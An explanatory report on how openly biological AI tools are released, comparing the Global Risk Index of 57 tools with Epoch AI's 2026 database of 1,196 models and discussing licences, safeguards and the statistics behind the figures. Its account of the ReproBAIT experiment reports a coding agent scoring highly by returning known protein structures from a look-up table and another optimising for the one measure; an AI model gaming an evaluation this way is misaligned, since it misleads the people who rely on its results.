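# How openly biological AI tools are released: what the surveys show

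## What it means for a biological AI tool to be open

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data that analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions. Researchers use them to study disease, search for drug candidates and design new proteins. Since 2025 several groups have surveyed these tools and counted how many are "open". What developers share ranges from everything an outsider needs to rebuild the tool to only a journal article. They often call a release open when they have shared just some of its parts.

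AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of such a tool. It predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein will fold from the protein's sequence of amino acids. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, classes AlphaFold as a specialised protein model, in contrast to protein language models such as ESM, which learn patterns from large numbers of protein sequences. ProteinMPNN does the reverse of AlphaFold. The user supplies a protein backbone, meaning the path the chain takes through space, and the model proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into that shape. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a genome model trained on DNA from all domains of life. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and help design DNA on the scale of a whole genome.

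Chatbots such as ChatGPT take in and return ordinary language on almost any topic. The inputs and outputs of biological AI tools are mostly sequences, coordinates and scores, which users need training to understand. Many advanced tools also require users to work from a command line, prepare input files and write scripts, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Biological models are also smaller than the models behind chatbots. Most of those in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Evo 2, with 40 billion, is among the largest. Many laboratories can therefore run such a model on their own machines once they have a copy, which is rarely possible with a frontier LLM (a leading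 general-purpose language model). The two kinds of system are becoming less distinct, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have begun to add chat interfaces to biological design software.

### The parts of a release

A university group that has trained a protein-design model like ProteinMPNN and wants to publish it can release or withhold five main things: the paper, the inference code, the weights, the training code and the training data.

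The paper describes the model's architecture, training and test results. Readers can use it to judge the method but not to run the model. They can also try to rebuild the model, which has become easier. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs on their own) the training data of three published tools, either the abstract or the full text of the paper, and 12 hours on a single graphics processor. On ProteinMPNN, the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 101% of the released model's score from the abstract and 109.5% from the full paper. The researchers attribute the excess to the agent optimising for that one measure and do not claim that it built a better tool. No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, a more complex model that generates new protein structures; the one agent with consistently high scores had returned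 known structures from a look-up table. The experiment somewhat overstates how much can be rebuilt from a paper alone, because every agent also had the training data and may have been trained on ProteinMPNN's public code. Still, for a simple tool whose data are public, withholding the code and weights now protects less than it used to.

Inference code is the program that loads a model and runs it on an input. The weights are the part of the model learned in training. If a group posts its inference code but keeps the weights private, outsiders can see how the model works but cannot use it. Anyone who has both can run the model on any input, as often as they like and without the group's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples to suit a new task.

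Training code shows how the group trained the model, and another laboratory can apply the same procedure to its own data. Training data allow outsiders to look for errors and biases or to build a different model. Together, the code and data are nearly as valuable as the weights, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equally good model from them, as Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security non-profit. They add that publishing code and data without weights still limits access if the training run costs too much to repeat, and that a developer who trained on unpublished data can control the model by controlling the data. Neither would limit access much if the imaginary group had trained a small model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures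 and the most common training source in Epoch AI's database.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a classification scheme for AI models in general, divides releases more finely, into 17 components, including evaluation data, the code that prepares the training data, and copies of the weights from partway through training. It also distinguishes completeness, which concerns which components are public, from openness, which concerns whether their licences allow people to use, change and share them freely. The word "open" is often used for both, but a release can score high on one and low on the other.

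### Ways of giving access

The group must also choose a release mode, which is how outsiders access the tool. The simplest is download, where anyone can take the files from a public site without identifying themselves. A web page lets a visitor submit a protein backbone and get suggested sequences, while the model stays on the group's server. A programming interface (API) lets a user's program send thousands of such requests to the server. Some interfaces also let users fine-tune the model with their own data without giving them the weights.

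With access on request, the developer decides who may obtain or use the tool, usually after checking identity or purpose. Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Carter and Butchello propose checks that increase with the tool's risk, from an institutional email address for the lowest-risk tools to documents for a specific project for the highest-risk ones, with checks one level lighter for users who get only API access. Finally, the developer may release nothing beyond the paper.

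A developer can combine these modes, and the most open one does not always reach the most people. Running downloaded weights takes computing equipment and some skill, so a biologist without either gets more from a good web interface than from the weights. Carter and Butchello therefore distinguish a model's openness from its accessibility.

### Open weights, open source and fully open

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale of seven levels, with general-purpose models as their examples. Applied to the imaginary protein model, the scale looks like this:

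| Level of access | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing to use; the group keeps the model to itself |
| Hosted access | A web page or app that returns suggested sequences |
| API access to the model | The same service, open to the outsider's own programs |
| API access to fine-tuning | The option of adapting the model with new data on the group's server |
| Open-weight | The weights, to download and run locally |
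| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | All the files, under a licence that rules out some uses |
| Fully open | All the files, with no restriction on use, change or sharing |

Open weights begin at the fifth level. A tool has open weights if anyone can download its learned parameters, even if the developer releases nothing else. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues consider the label wrong in most cases because the developers have not released the training code or data. Their example is Meta's Llama family of language models, which comes with inference code only and has a restrictive licence. A tool is fully open if its weights, code and training data are all public under a licence that does not restrict use.

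Open source in the strict sense is close to fully open but less demanding about training data. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that approves open-source software licences, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish all the data because, according to the questions and answers that accompany the definition, training data matter for studying a model but practitioners do not necessarily work from them when they modify one. If the imaginary group had trained partly on laboratory measurements that a partner company refuses to release, the tool could count as open source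 with a thorough description of those measurements, but it would not be fully open.

According to Carter and Butchello, many model developers in the life sciences call a model fully open source if its code, data and weights are all public, regardless of its licence. Such a model can still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition if its licence forbids commercial use.

The seven-level scale also fits biology imperfectly in how it treats weights. Its top three levels all include them, so a group that publishes its code and data but not its weights has no obvious place on the scale. A group that sends its weights to approved applicants has no obvious place either. Epoch AI avoids this problem by giving each model one or more labels (open inference code, open training code, open weights, open data, API access, web interface, unreleased).

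### Licences and safeguards

A licence sets the legal terms under which people may use, change and share code, weights or data. Software developers commonly choose the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which allow almost any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. Creative Commons licences serve a similar purpose for papers and datasets. Other licences forbid commercial use or list prohibited purposes, and *The Model Openness Framework* classes material under such terms as "source available". Of two language models, it therefore rates GPT-J, released under Apache 2.0, as open and BLOOM, whose licence restricts certain uses, as source available.

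A safeguard is a concrete measure against misuse, such as removing hazardous training data, screening outputs or restricting access. Licences and safeguards vary independently. The imaginary group could put a strict non-commercial licence on a model that has no safeguard, which would protect its business interests but do nothing about misuse. It could also put the permissive MIT licence on a model after removing hazardous sequences from its training data. The one overlap is access on request, which is a release mode and also a safeguard if the developer checks users to prevent misuse.

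Views differ on how much a licence can do to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited, and conclude that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms. Carter and Butchello expect more from licences, and for riskier tools they suggest a signed agreement instead of a box to click. These views can be reconciled, because a signed agreement, unlike an anonymous download, identifies the user against whom the developer can enforce the terms.

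Whether a safeguard still works after a model is released depends on where the safeguard operates. If the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can log and screen requests, investigate unusual volumes, withhold outputs and close accounts, and an improved check applies to every user as soon as it is installed. None of these checks applies to a copy that someone runs from downloaded weights, because that copy sends nothing to the server. Measures inside the model, such as gaps the developer left in the training data, are still present in the downloaded copy, but the developer can't prevent users from modifying it. Epoch AI therefore warns against treating the presence of a safeguard as evidence that nobody could use a model for harm.

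Controls outside the model matter more for biological AI tools than for chatbots. A chatbot's developer can train it to decline harmful requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that biological foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse, so safety depends mostly on external controls. This is probably a little too broad, since Bengio and colleagues list training models to refuse queries about pathogenic viruses among the available safeguards. But a protein-design model usually receives only a set of backbone coordinates, which reveal very little about why someone submitted them.

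### Why people count releases

Scientists need access to these tools, often to the code, data and weights together, to reproduce, review and build on published results. Public weights also help laboratories that could not afford the original training run, and 58 models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of a single family of protein language models, ESM-2. But nobody can take a release back. Hosting sites can remove a model, which will stop many casual users, though copies remain wherever people have saved them. This is a concern because, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, some of the tools that speed up drug discovery could also help people who want to cause harm. One more open model may add little to what is already public, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, and assessing one tool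 at a time will not show the total. Counting releases is one way to see the total, and the two largest efforts so far are the Global Risk Index, which rated the openness of 57 leading tools, and Epoch AI's 2026 database of 1,196 models.

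## The Global Risk Index: openness among 57 leading tools

The Global Risk Index is the older of these two efforts. Toby Webster, Richard Moulange and four colleagues published it in September 2025 as *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. RAND Europe, the European arm of the US research organisation RAND, produced it jointly with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The researchers rated how much particular tools call for action against misuse, and recorded openness among other things. Policy writers often quote their finding that 61.5% of the tools with the highest rating were fully open source.

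Zakaria (2026), one of the index's six authors, explained in the webinar *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* why biological tools need their own assessment. Existing safety frameworks were made for large language models and depend on content filters and refusals. Governments can also influence frontier LLMs through the expensive hardware that developers need, for example by restricting chip exports. Such restrictions may have little effect on biological tools, because many need only modest computing power and public data, and their developers work in dozens of countries.

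The index was meant to help governments and researchers choose which tools to assess in more depth, including by computational testing. A high rating is therefore a reason to test a tool, and doesn't mean that anyone has shown it to be dangerous in practice.

### How the researchers built the index

The researchers defined eight categories of tools, searched for tools in each category, shortlisted the leading ones, described the landscape, assessed each shortlisted tool and combined the results into one score per tool. Epoch AI later reused the categories for its 2026 database.

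| Category | What the tools help researchers do |
|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Adapt viruses to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy |
| Protein engineering | Design new proteins or change existing ones |
| Small biomolecule design | Propose small molecules, such as candidate drugs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Plan changes to DNA or compose new sequences |
| Pathogen property prediction | Estimate the traits of a virus or bacterium |
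| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Predict how a pathogen's molecules interact with those of its host |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Predict immune responses and choose vaccine components |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Plan, simulate or run laboratory work |

The categories are broad. The last one includes software for planning and running experiments, so an inventory limited to protein and genome models would leave out some of these tools.

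The search found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107, but the difference doesn't affect the openness figures, which cover only the shortlisted tools. According to the same review, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Zakaria reports rapid growth in all eight categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published a month after the index, also uses the researchers' data to chart the growing number of tools.

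The researchers chose 57 state-of-the-art tools from this inventory, about one in twenty. The tools came from developers in 24 countries, and most had been released in the 18 months before the research. The shortlist therefore shows how developers release the newest and strongest tools, and the other thousand or so may be released quite differently.

The researchers then assessed each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. Misuse-relevant capabilities are things the tool can do that would be useful to someone with harmful aims. Maturity and availability cover how far the tool has developed beyond a prototype and how easily people can obtain it. The researchers combined the two assessments into a composite score, which placed each tool in one of three groups.

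| Recommendation | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |
| Consider action | 15 | 26% |
| Recommended action | 13 | 23% |

RAND labels 13 tools "Red", the highest group, which indicates high concern, and 15 "Amber", the middle group, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon paper that builds on the index, reports that protein engineering had the most Red tools. It also reports that the United States ranked first and the United Kingdom third in the index's scores for countries' contributions.

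### What the index found about openness

Of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, which works out to 47 tools. Of the 13 tools in the highest group, 61.5% were fully open source, which works out to 8 tools.

The two percentages are based on different tests of openness, so they don't show that the most concerning tools are less open than the rest. The 82.5% includes any tool with at least one open component, even if the developer released only the inference code. The 61.5% comes from a much stricter test. Under the looser test, the share of the 13 most concerning tools counted as open would be at least 61.5% and possibly 100%.

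It is less clear how strict the second test was. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both describe the eight tools as "fully open source", while Zakaria calls them "open source". Neither phrase makes clear which files a developer must have published. Since the researchers counted tools with at least one open component separately, "fully" most likely means that all the main components were public. It may not mean that the licence was unrestricted, since many life-science developers disregard the licence when they use the term "open source". If, for example, two of the eight tools had licences that ruled out commercial use, only six of the 13 (46%) would be fully open in the strict sense.

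The strict sense of "open" is not necessarily the one that matters for misuse, since the weights and inference code are enough to run a tool. Some of the five top-rated tools that failed the test may have open weights and lack only public training data or training code. More than eight top-rated tools could therefore be available for anyone to download and run, though fewer than eight might meet every condition for being fully open.

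### How far 8 of 13 can be generalised

With only 13 tools in the group, classifying one differently would have moved the share by almost eight points. One more tool scoring just high enough to join the group would have changed the share to 64% if that tool was fully open, or 57% if it was not.

A confidence interval gives a sense of the uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a version that works better for small samples than the simplest textbook formula. It contains every true share *p* that lies close enough to the observed share *p̂*, where "close enough" for a 95% interval means

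|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Solving for *p* with *p̂* = 8/13 and *n* = 13 tools gives a range from about 0.36 to 0.82. If the 13 tools were a random draw from a large pool of concerning tools, this would be the plausible range for the share of that pool that is fully open.

Even this wide range makes the figure look more reliable than it is, because the 13 tools were not a random sample. The researchers chose 57 tools for being state of the art and then took those with the highest scores. There is no sampling error for the 13 themselves, because the researchers looked at all of them. An interval matters only when someone applies the 61.5% to other tools, and then the bigger problem is that those tools may differ systematically from the 13. A tool is easier to find if its developer has published a lot about it, which would make the share of open tools in the index too high.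 The newest tools might also come more often from companies that keep their weights private, which would make it too low. The Wilson interval covers only random sampling error, so it accounts for neither possibility.

The count of eight is more useful than the percentage. If the researchers' ratings are sound, at least eight tools that they thought called for action were already public in 2025, whatever the share among other tools. The index is clear evidence that some concerning tools are released openly, but much weaker evidence of how common this is.

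### Availability as part of the rating

The composite score also makes it harder to tell whether the riskiest tools tend to be open, because availability is part of the score. Manlangit and colleagues describe the index as rating misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes the high ratings to dangerous capabilities together with accessibility. If availability raises the score, a tool that anyone can download is more likely to reach the highest group than an equally capable tool that its developer keeps private. Some of the openness among the 13 would then come from how the researchers chose them.

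A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose researchers give each tool one, two or three points for capability and the same for availability, all nine combinations are equally common, and tools with a total of five or six go into the top group. The combinations that qualify are two points for capability and three for availability, three and two, and three and three. Two of these three have the highest availability score, so two-thirds of the top group are highly available, compared with one-third of all the tools, even though capability and availability are unrelated in this example.

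The index's actual scoring may produce a smaller effect. If capability counted for much more than availability, hardly any tool would reach the top group through availability alone. The descriptions by Zakaria, by Manlangit and colleagues, and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* list the factors but not their weights, so the size of the effect is unknown. Availability also differs from openness, since a closed model with a good web page can be highly available.

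Including availability makes sense for the index's purpose. A government that can examine only a few tools should start with those people can obtain, since outsiders can't misuse a model that has no users and never leaves the developer's servers. But including availability also makes the ratings unsuitable for testing whether developers release dangerous tools more freely than others. That test would require ranking the tools by capability alone, then comparing how open the most and least capable ones are.

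They seem to have done something close to this. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the analysis found no correlation between the tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and their accessibility. This result is better evidence of developers' behaviour than the 61.5% figure, because it covers all 57 tools and keeps availability out of the measure of risk. If it is right, developers of the more worrying tools were no more cautious about access than other developers.

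This result has two limitations. With 57 tools, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a mild tendency towards caution. All 57 tools were also state of the art, which narrows the differences in capability and makes any link with access harder to detect. A comparison across the whole inventory of more than a thousand tools might have given a different result.

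### The other 44 tools

The 61.5% could also be compared with the share of fully open tools among the 44 that received a lower rating, but neither RAND's summary of the index nor the text of Zakaria's slides includes that share. Without it, the 61.5% doesn't show whether the highest-rated tools are more or less open than the others.

The 82.5% figure only slightly limits how many of the 44 tools outside the highest group could be fully open. Of the 47 tools with at least one open component, between eight and 13 are in the highest group, because eight of that group's 13 tools are fully open. So 34 to 39 of the other 44 have an open component, and anywhere from none to 39 could be fully open.

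Even if the missing number were known, it might not show whether the highest-rated tools are more open than the rest. If 22 of the other 44 were fully open, the highest-rated tools would look more open, at 62% compared with 50%, but with only 13 tools in the group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. By the standard test for comparing two proportions, any share from about 32% to 84% among the 44 would be statistically indistinguishable from 61.5%. Like the Wilson interval, this test has the weakness of relying on random samples.

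### Why the names matter

The researchers didn't publish the names of the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate way to avoid an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In their own paper, they likewise discussed tools only by category and kept the data files that link tools to risks out of their public code repository, because a list of capable, poorly governed tools could help someone find one to misuse.

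The case for withholding the names is less obvious for tools that are already public, since anyone can find and download the eight fully open ones without help from the index. Publishing the names would reveal which tools specialists judged most concerning after comparing dozens. An expert in protein design could probably form a similar view alone, so withholding the names matters more for people who lack the knowledge to choose. Publication could also prompt people to save copies of the tools before developers had time to restrict access.

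There are drawbacks as well. Outsiders can't look up the eight tools' licences and files to check whether they really are fully open, which would otherwise take an afternoon. They can't see whether the researchers rated comparable tools consistently, or update the figures when a developer publishes weights that were private in 2025 or moves a tool behind an application form. A developer whose tool is among the 13 can't learn this from the report and would have to hear it privately from the researchers.

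Manlangit and colleagues tried to build on the index by working out which US and UK rules apply to protein engineering tools, the category with the most top-rated tools. Without the index's list of tools, they started from an Epoch AI dataset of 361 protein engineering models. They could assign a country to 103 of them, based on where each paper's corresponding author worked, which gave them 42 American and 11 British models. They acknowledge that the result is only a stand-in for the tools in the index. It leaves out several influential protein models because the dataset either classed them as general purpose or did not contain them. The paper is a quick piece of work, but better-resourced researchers without access to the list would also have to use a substitute.

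Two tables could recover some of the lost information without naming the tools the specialists consider most dangerous. The first would count the fully open, partly open and closed tools in each of the three groups, which would supply the missing comparison with the other 44. The second would sort the tools by capability alone, which would remove the effect of availability on the ratings.

### The Risk Index Observatory

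The index describes the field at one moment, and most of the tools on its shortlist were less than 18 months old when the researchers examined them. RAND is now developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory (RIO), which is supposed to update its assessments continuously. Automated web searches would look for new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the subject would first screen the technical descriptions, and experts would then review the tools that appear to matter most. The assessments would again cover capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse.

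This would help with some problems in the 2025 figures. Repeated assessments with the same method could show whether the most concerning tools are becoming more or less open, which a single count cannot show. Assessing more tools would also make the percentages more stable. But the first screening would depend on what developers write about their tools, so it could miss tools with thin or missing documentation.

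RAND has adopted a compromise on publication in which the public website would contain summaries and charts, while trusted government audiences would get more detailed dashboards and assessments. Officials could then act on individual tools, but independent researchers still could not check the classifications behind the public figures.

The project also includes a calculator for developers. A developer would enter its model's characteristics and release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. This could help with decisions about openness, because the developer could compare release modes before publishing. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate.

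Zakaria presented the Observatory as a plan in January 2026. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page lists it as a project dated 1 June 2026 and describes it as a continuously updated platform. However, RAND's page for the project itself describes the Observatory as under development, with the website, dashboards and calculator yet to come.

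## Epoch AI's 2026 database: how open 1,196 models are

Epoch AI's database covers 1,196 models, about twenty times as many tools as the Global Risk Index assessed, but a language model did nearly all the reading for most of them. David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain built the database, and Epoch AI published the results in February 2026. Sentinel Bio, which had funded Epoch AI's earlier work on biological models, commissioned the database.

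The researchers found public inference code for 58% of the models and open weights for 23%. The 23% is probably too low, because the language model looked for weights only in the text of each paper, and developers can post weights without mentioning them there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also quotes a figure of 23%, but that is the share of tools in the Global Risk Index's highest group.

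### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

Epoch AI aimed to cover models released since about September 2024. It adapted its nine categories from the Global Risk Index by merging the two on pathogens, replacing experimental design with two categories of research agents, and adding one for general-purpose models. A research agent is a system, often built around a language model, that carries out parts of a research project, such as reviewing the literature or operating other software. The general-purpose category includes frontier LLMs like GPT-5 as well as biological models like Evo 2, so the percentages cover some systems that most biologists would not call biological tools.

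The researchers searched three academic databases with sets of keywords. To find protein engineering models, for example, they looked for papers containing both a phrase such as "protein design" and one such as "deep learning". RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied the first version of the keywords. The search returned about 34,000 papers, and the researchers added well-known models by hand in case the search had missed them.

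Most of these papers did not describe a new model in one of the nine categories, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on its title and abstract. They kept the papers marked "Maybe" because they considered losing a relevant paper worse than checking an irrelevant one. A language model then screened the full text of the remaining papers.

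That second step required a copy of each paper. The researchers downloaded many in bulk from preprint servers, where scientists post papers before or alongside journal publication. Of the 643 papers they could not get this way, they downloaded 478 by hand and dropped the other 165, which they would have had to buy one at a time.

Finally, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted each model's details from the papers, including its name, category, size, training data and accessibility. It created a separate entry for each official version of a model, so the percentages are shares of model versions, not of research projects. Five sizes of one model, all released with open weights, count as five open-weight models.

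The researchers designated 72 models as notable. A model qualified if it came from a prominent developer, had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub (a code-sharing site where stars roughly indicate popularity), had a paper with over 100 citations, or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. The researchers could also add models at their discretion. For each notable model, one researcher went through the paper and confirmed or corrected every field by hand.

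The other 1,124 models, 94% of the total, received only AI-assisted annotation. The researchers checked every entry that reported a safeguard, but they describe no similar check of the access labels and report no error rate for them. They could estimate the error rate by counting how often the person who checked the notable models had to correct Gemini, though papers on prominent models may be easier or harder to interpret than the rest.

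### The access figures

Epoch AI reports the following shares. The numbers of models are calculated from the rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

| What is available | Share of models | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | 58% | 694 |
| Training data | 46% | 550 |
| Training code | 28% | 335 |
| Weights | 23% | 275 |
| Programming interface (API) only | 3.8% | 45 |

The first four shares add up to 155% because one model can have several labels. For example, a protein model released with its inference code, weights and training data counts in three of the first four rows. The last row covers the 45 models that are available only through an API. Some of these are probably frontier LLMs, which companies commonly sell that way, so the API-only share among specialised biological tools is probably lower than 3.8%.

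Epoch AI concludes that most models do not restrict access, which is true in the sense that few developers make users go through an API. But missing parts of a release can keep people from using a model just as effectively as a restriction. Since 58% of models have inference code and only 23% have weights, at least 35% have inference code but no recorded weights. As far as the database shows, an outsider would have to retrain these models before using them.

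This can be less of an obstacle for models that developers fine-tuned from an existing one. The database includes 253 of them. After ESM-2, the most common starting points are the protein language model ProtBERT, with 15 adaptations, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2, with seven each. If the original model is public and the developer has shared the extra training data, repeating the fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

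Open weights may also be the wrong measure of openness for some models. Some research agents consist of instructions and software that send requests to a commercial language model. Their developers trained no model, so they have no weights to release, but the agents still count among the 77% of models without open weights. Agents could make up at most about a quarter of the database, because protein engineering and small biomolecule design account for nearly half, and genetic modification and general-purpose models for about 13% each. Among models that have their own weights, the share with open weights is therefore somewhat higher than 23%.

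### How many models could be fully open

A fully open model must include every part of a release. Epoch AI's report gives the number of models that include each part, but not the number that include them all. The separate totals still set limits on that number.

The upper limit is the smallest of the four shares. Only 23% of the models have open weights, so no more than 23% can have open weights and everything else. For the lower limit, imagine 100 models, of which 23 have open weights and 28 have public training code. These could be 51 different models, and then not one would have both. The general rule for four shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ is

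max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ − 3) ≤ share with all four ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄)

From the totals alone, anywhere from none to about 275 of the 1,196 models could have all four parts public. None is possible because the four shares add up to 1.55, which is less than 3. The same reasoning gives limits for other combinations.

| Combination | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
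|---|---|---|
| Inference code and training data | 4% | 46% |
| Inference code and weights | 0% | 23% |
| Inference code without weights | 35% | 58% |
| Weights, or else both training code and training data | 23% | 51% |
| All four parts | 0% | 23% |

The fourth row matters for misuse risk because, as Carter and Butchello noted, someone with a model's training code and data can recreate its weights. Between 23% and 51% of the models come with either their weights or the materials to recreate them.

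The true share with all four parts is very unlikely to be zero. If developers decided about each part independently, it would be 0.58 × 0.46 × 0.28 × 0.23, or about 1.7%, which is some 20 models. Developers who publish one part are probably more willing to publish the others, which would push the share well above 1.7%. Epoch AI has published the database apart from its safeguard entries, so anyone can download it and count the models with all four labels. That count would still reflect any errors in the labels, and it would not account for licences.

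### What Gemini could and could not record

Epoch AI also published the instructions it gave Gemini, so outsiders can check what the labels mean. Gemini could choose from "Open source", "Open weights", "Open data", "API access", "Web interface" and "Unreleased", and had to support each label with a word-for-word quotation from the paper. If the paper did not describe access, Gemini had to leave the field empty. It could choose "Unreleased" only if the paper explicitly stated that the model was not public.

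This is a sensible way to stop a language model from guessing. A paper may not mention its model's weights because the developers are keeping them private, plan to post them later, or did not think to mention them, and Gemini cannot determine the reason from the text.

But a percentage doesn't distinguish "closed" from "not mentioned". A model with an empty field counts as lacking open weights, just like a model that its developer refuses to release. The 23% therefore doesn't mean that 77% of developers keep their weights private. The field may be completely empty for up to 38% of the models, since 58% have inference code and another 3.8% are available only through an API.

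The code figures are harder to interpret because the report gives one for inference code and another for training code, but the published instructions contain only one code label, "Open source", defined as public training code. The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers got from one label to two. They may have used a later version of the instructions or sorted the quotations in a separate step. Either way, outsiders can't check the 58%, the highest of the access figures, against the rule that produced it.

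Authors often write only that their code is available and give a link. Following the link would show whether the folder contained training scripts, inference scripts or both, but Gemini had only the sentence. If the researchers treated such sentences as evidence of inference code alone, the 28% for training code would be too low, and some of the gap between 28% and 58% would come from authors' wording.

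The label for open data is ambiguous in a different way. Gemini was supposed to assign it if the training data were publicly released. Many developers train on public archives such as the Protein Data Bank, which appears in 159 entries, or UniProt, a database of protein sequences, which appears in 93. One developer might publish the exact set of proteins its model trained on, with duplicates and errors removed, while another might only name the archive. Both could truthfully write that their data are public, but only the first has released the data outsiders need to repeat the training exactly.

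### Why 23% is probably too low

*H3BERTa*, a paper on a language model for antibodies, makes Gemini's task easy because it has one statement to quote about the weights and another about the data. The paper states that the weights of all its trained models are on Zenodo, a public archive for research files, and that the H3BERTa weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also states that the training datasets have been deposited.

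Other authors may publish the same files and write only that their code is on GitHub. The weights might be in the same folder as the code, or the folder might link to a Hugging Face page. Developers can also add weights months after the paper appears, for example because other researchers ask for them. In each case the weights are public, but Gemini has no sentence to quote and can't assign the label. The problem is likely to be common, because sharing practices in the life sciences are still unsettled. *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*, an overview of one of the main public providers of biological data, reports that researchers who share their models at all generally use platforms like Hugging Face or code repositories. The institute has been testing its own collection, BioAIrepo, where developers describe their models and link to the data behind them, but in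 September 2025 it held only a small number of models.

An audit of a narrower group of models gives an idea of how much a survey's results depend on its method. For *Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016*, Eaves, Needs and Woldring (2026) examined 50 models that predict how strongly a molecule, such as a candidate drug, binds to a protein. All 50 were published between 2021 and 2024 and tested on the same benchmark. The researchers went through the public files and tried to run the models instead of relying on the papers.

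| Public part | Epoch AI, from papers | Eaves and colleagues, from files |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | 58% | 76% |
| Training code | 28% | 74% |
| Weights | 23% | 46% |

All three shares are higher in the audit than in the database. The share with weights is twice as high, and the difference is largest for training code. Almost as many audited models had training code (37) as inference code (38), which supports the suspicion that Epoch AI's 28% misses a lot of training code that developers posted without describing it.

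The comparison can't show that Epoch AI missed half of the open weights. The audit covers only models in one small field that were tested on a popular benchmark, so their developers had reason to expect that others would want to run them. The models are also older, so their developers had more time to post files. One way to allow for some of these differences is to compare how many models have weights with how many have inference code. The audit found 23 models with weights and 38 with inference code. If the ratio were the same in Epoch AI's database, where 58% of models have inference code, about 35% (58% × 23/38) would have open weights. This is a rough illustration of how far the true share might be from 23%, not an estimate.

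The share is higher still in informal lists of prominent models. *Biological Foundation Models*, a web index updated in June 2026, marks 228 of its 323 models and resources (71%) as having open code and weights. The index is weak evidence because its access labels are "best-effort" and people are more likely to list models they can download.

Coding from papers can also make the share too high, because authors sometimes announce weights that they never post or post only in part. In the audit, TopoFormer's developers had reported a result that combined ten fine-tuned models but had released weights for only three. Under Epoch AI's rules, a sentence announcing the release would probably have been enough for the label. For three other models, Eaves and colleagues found several files of weights and no explanation of which one had produced the published result. They could run 17 of the 50 models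 from the developers' own materials, and only nine of the 17 reproduced the reported accuracy.

Still, the database probably misses released weights more often than it counts weights that were announced but never released. Developers who mention weights in a paper have usually prepared the files, but they can easily release weights without mentioning them there. Gemini also had to leave the field empty whenever it was in doubt.

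If all 165 papers behind individual paywalls had qualified for the database and each had added one model, the share of models with open weights would be between about 20% (if none of the added models had open weights) and about 32% (if all of them did). The real effect is almost certainly much smaller. These papers had passed only the first screen, so some would not have qualified. If authors who don't post free copies of their papers are also less likely to post their weights, including these papers would lower the share slightly.

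About 920 models in the database have no label for open weights. Checking 100 of them at random, by following the links in their papers and looking for weights, could settle most of the uncertainty about Epoch AI's 23% figure. If 20 of the 100 had public weights, the estimated share for the whole database would be about 38%, with a margin of error from roughly 32% to 45%. If only two did, Epoch AI's figure would be nearly right. The check would take one person a few days and would test the figure much better than any comparison with other surveys.

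### No column for licences

The database has columns for access labels and access notes, but none for licences. Under the published definition, Gemini could label a model "Open source" if the developer had released the code "under an open license or as a public repo/package", so a model whose code is in a public repository with no licence qualifies.

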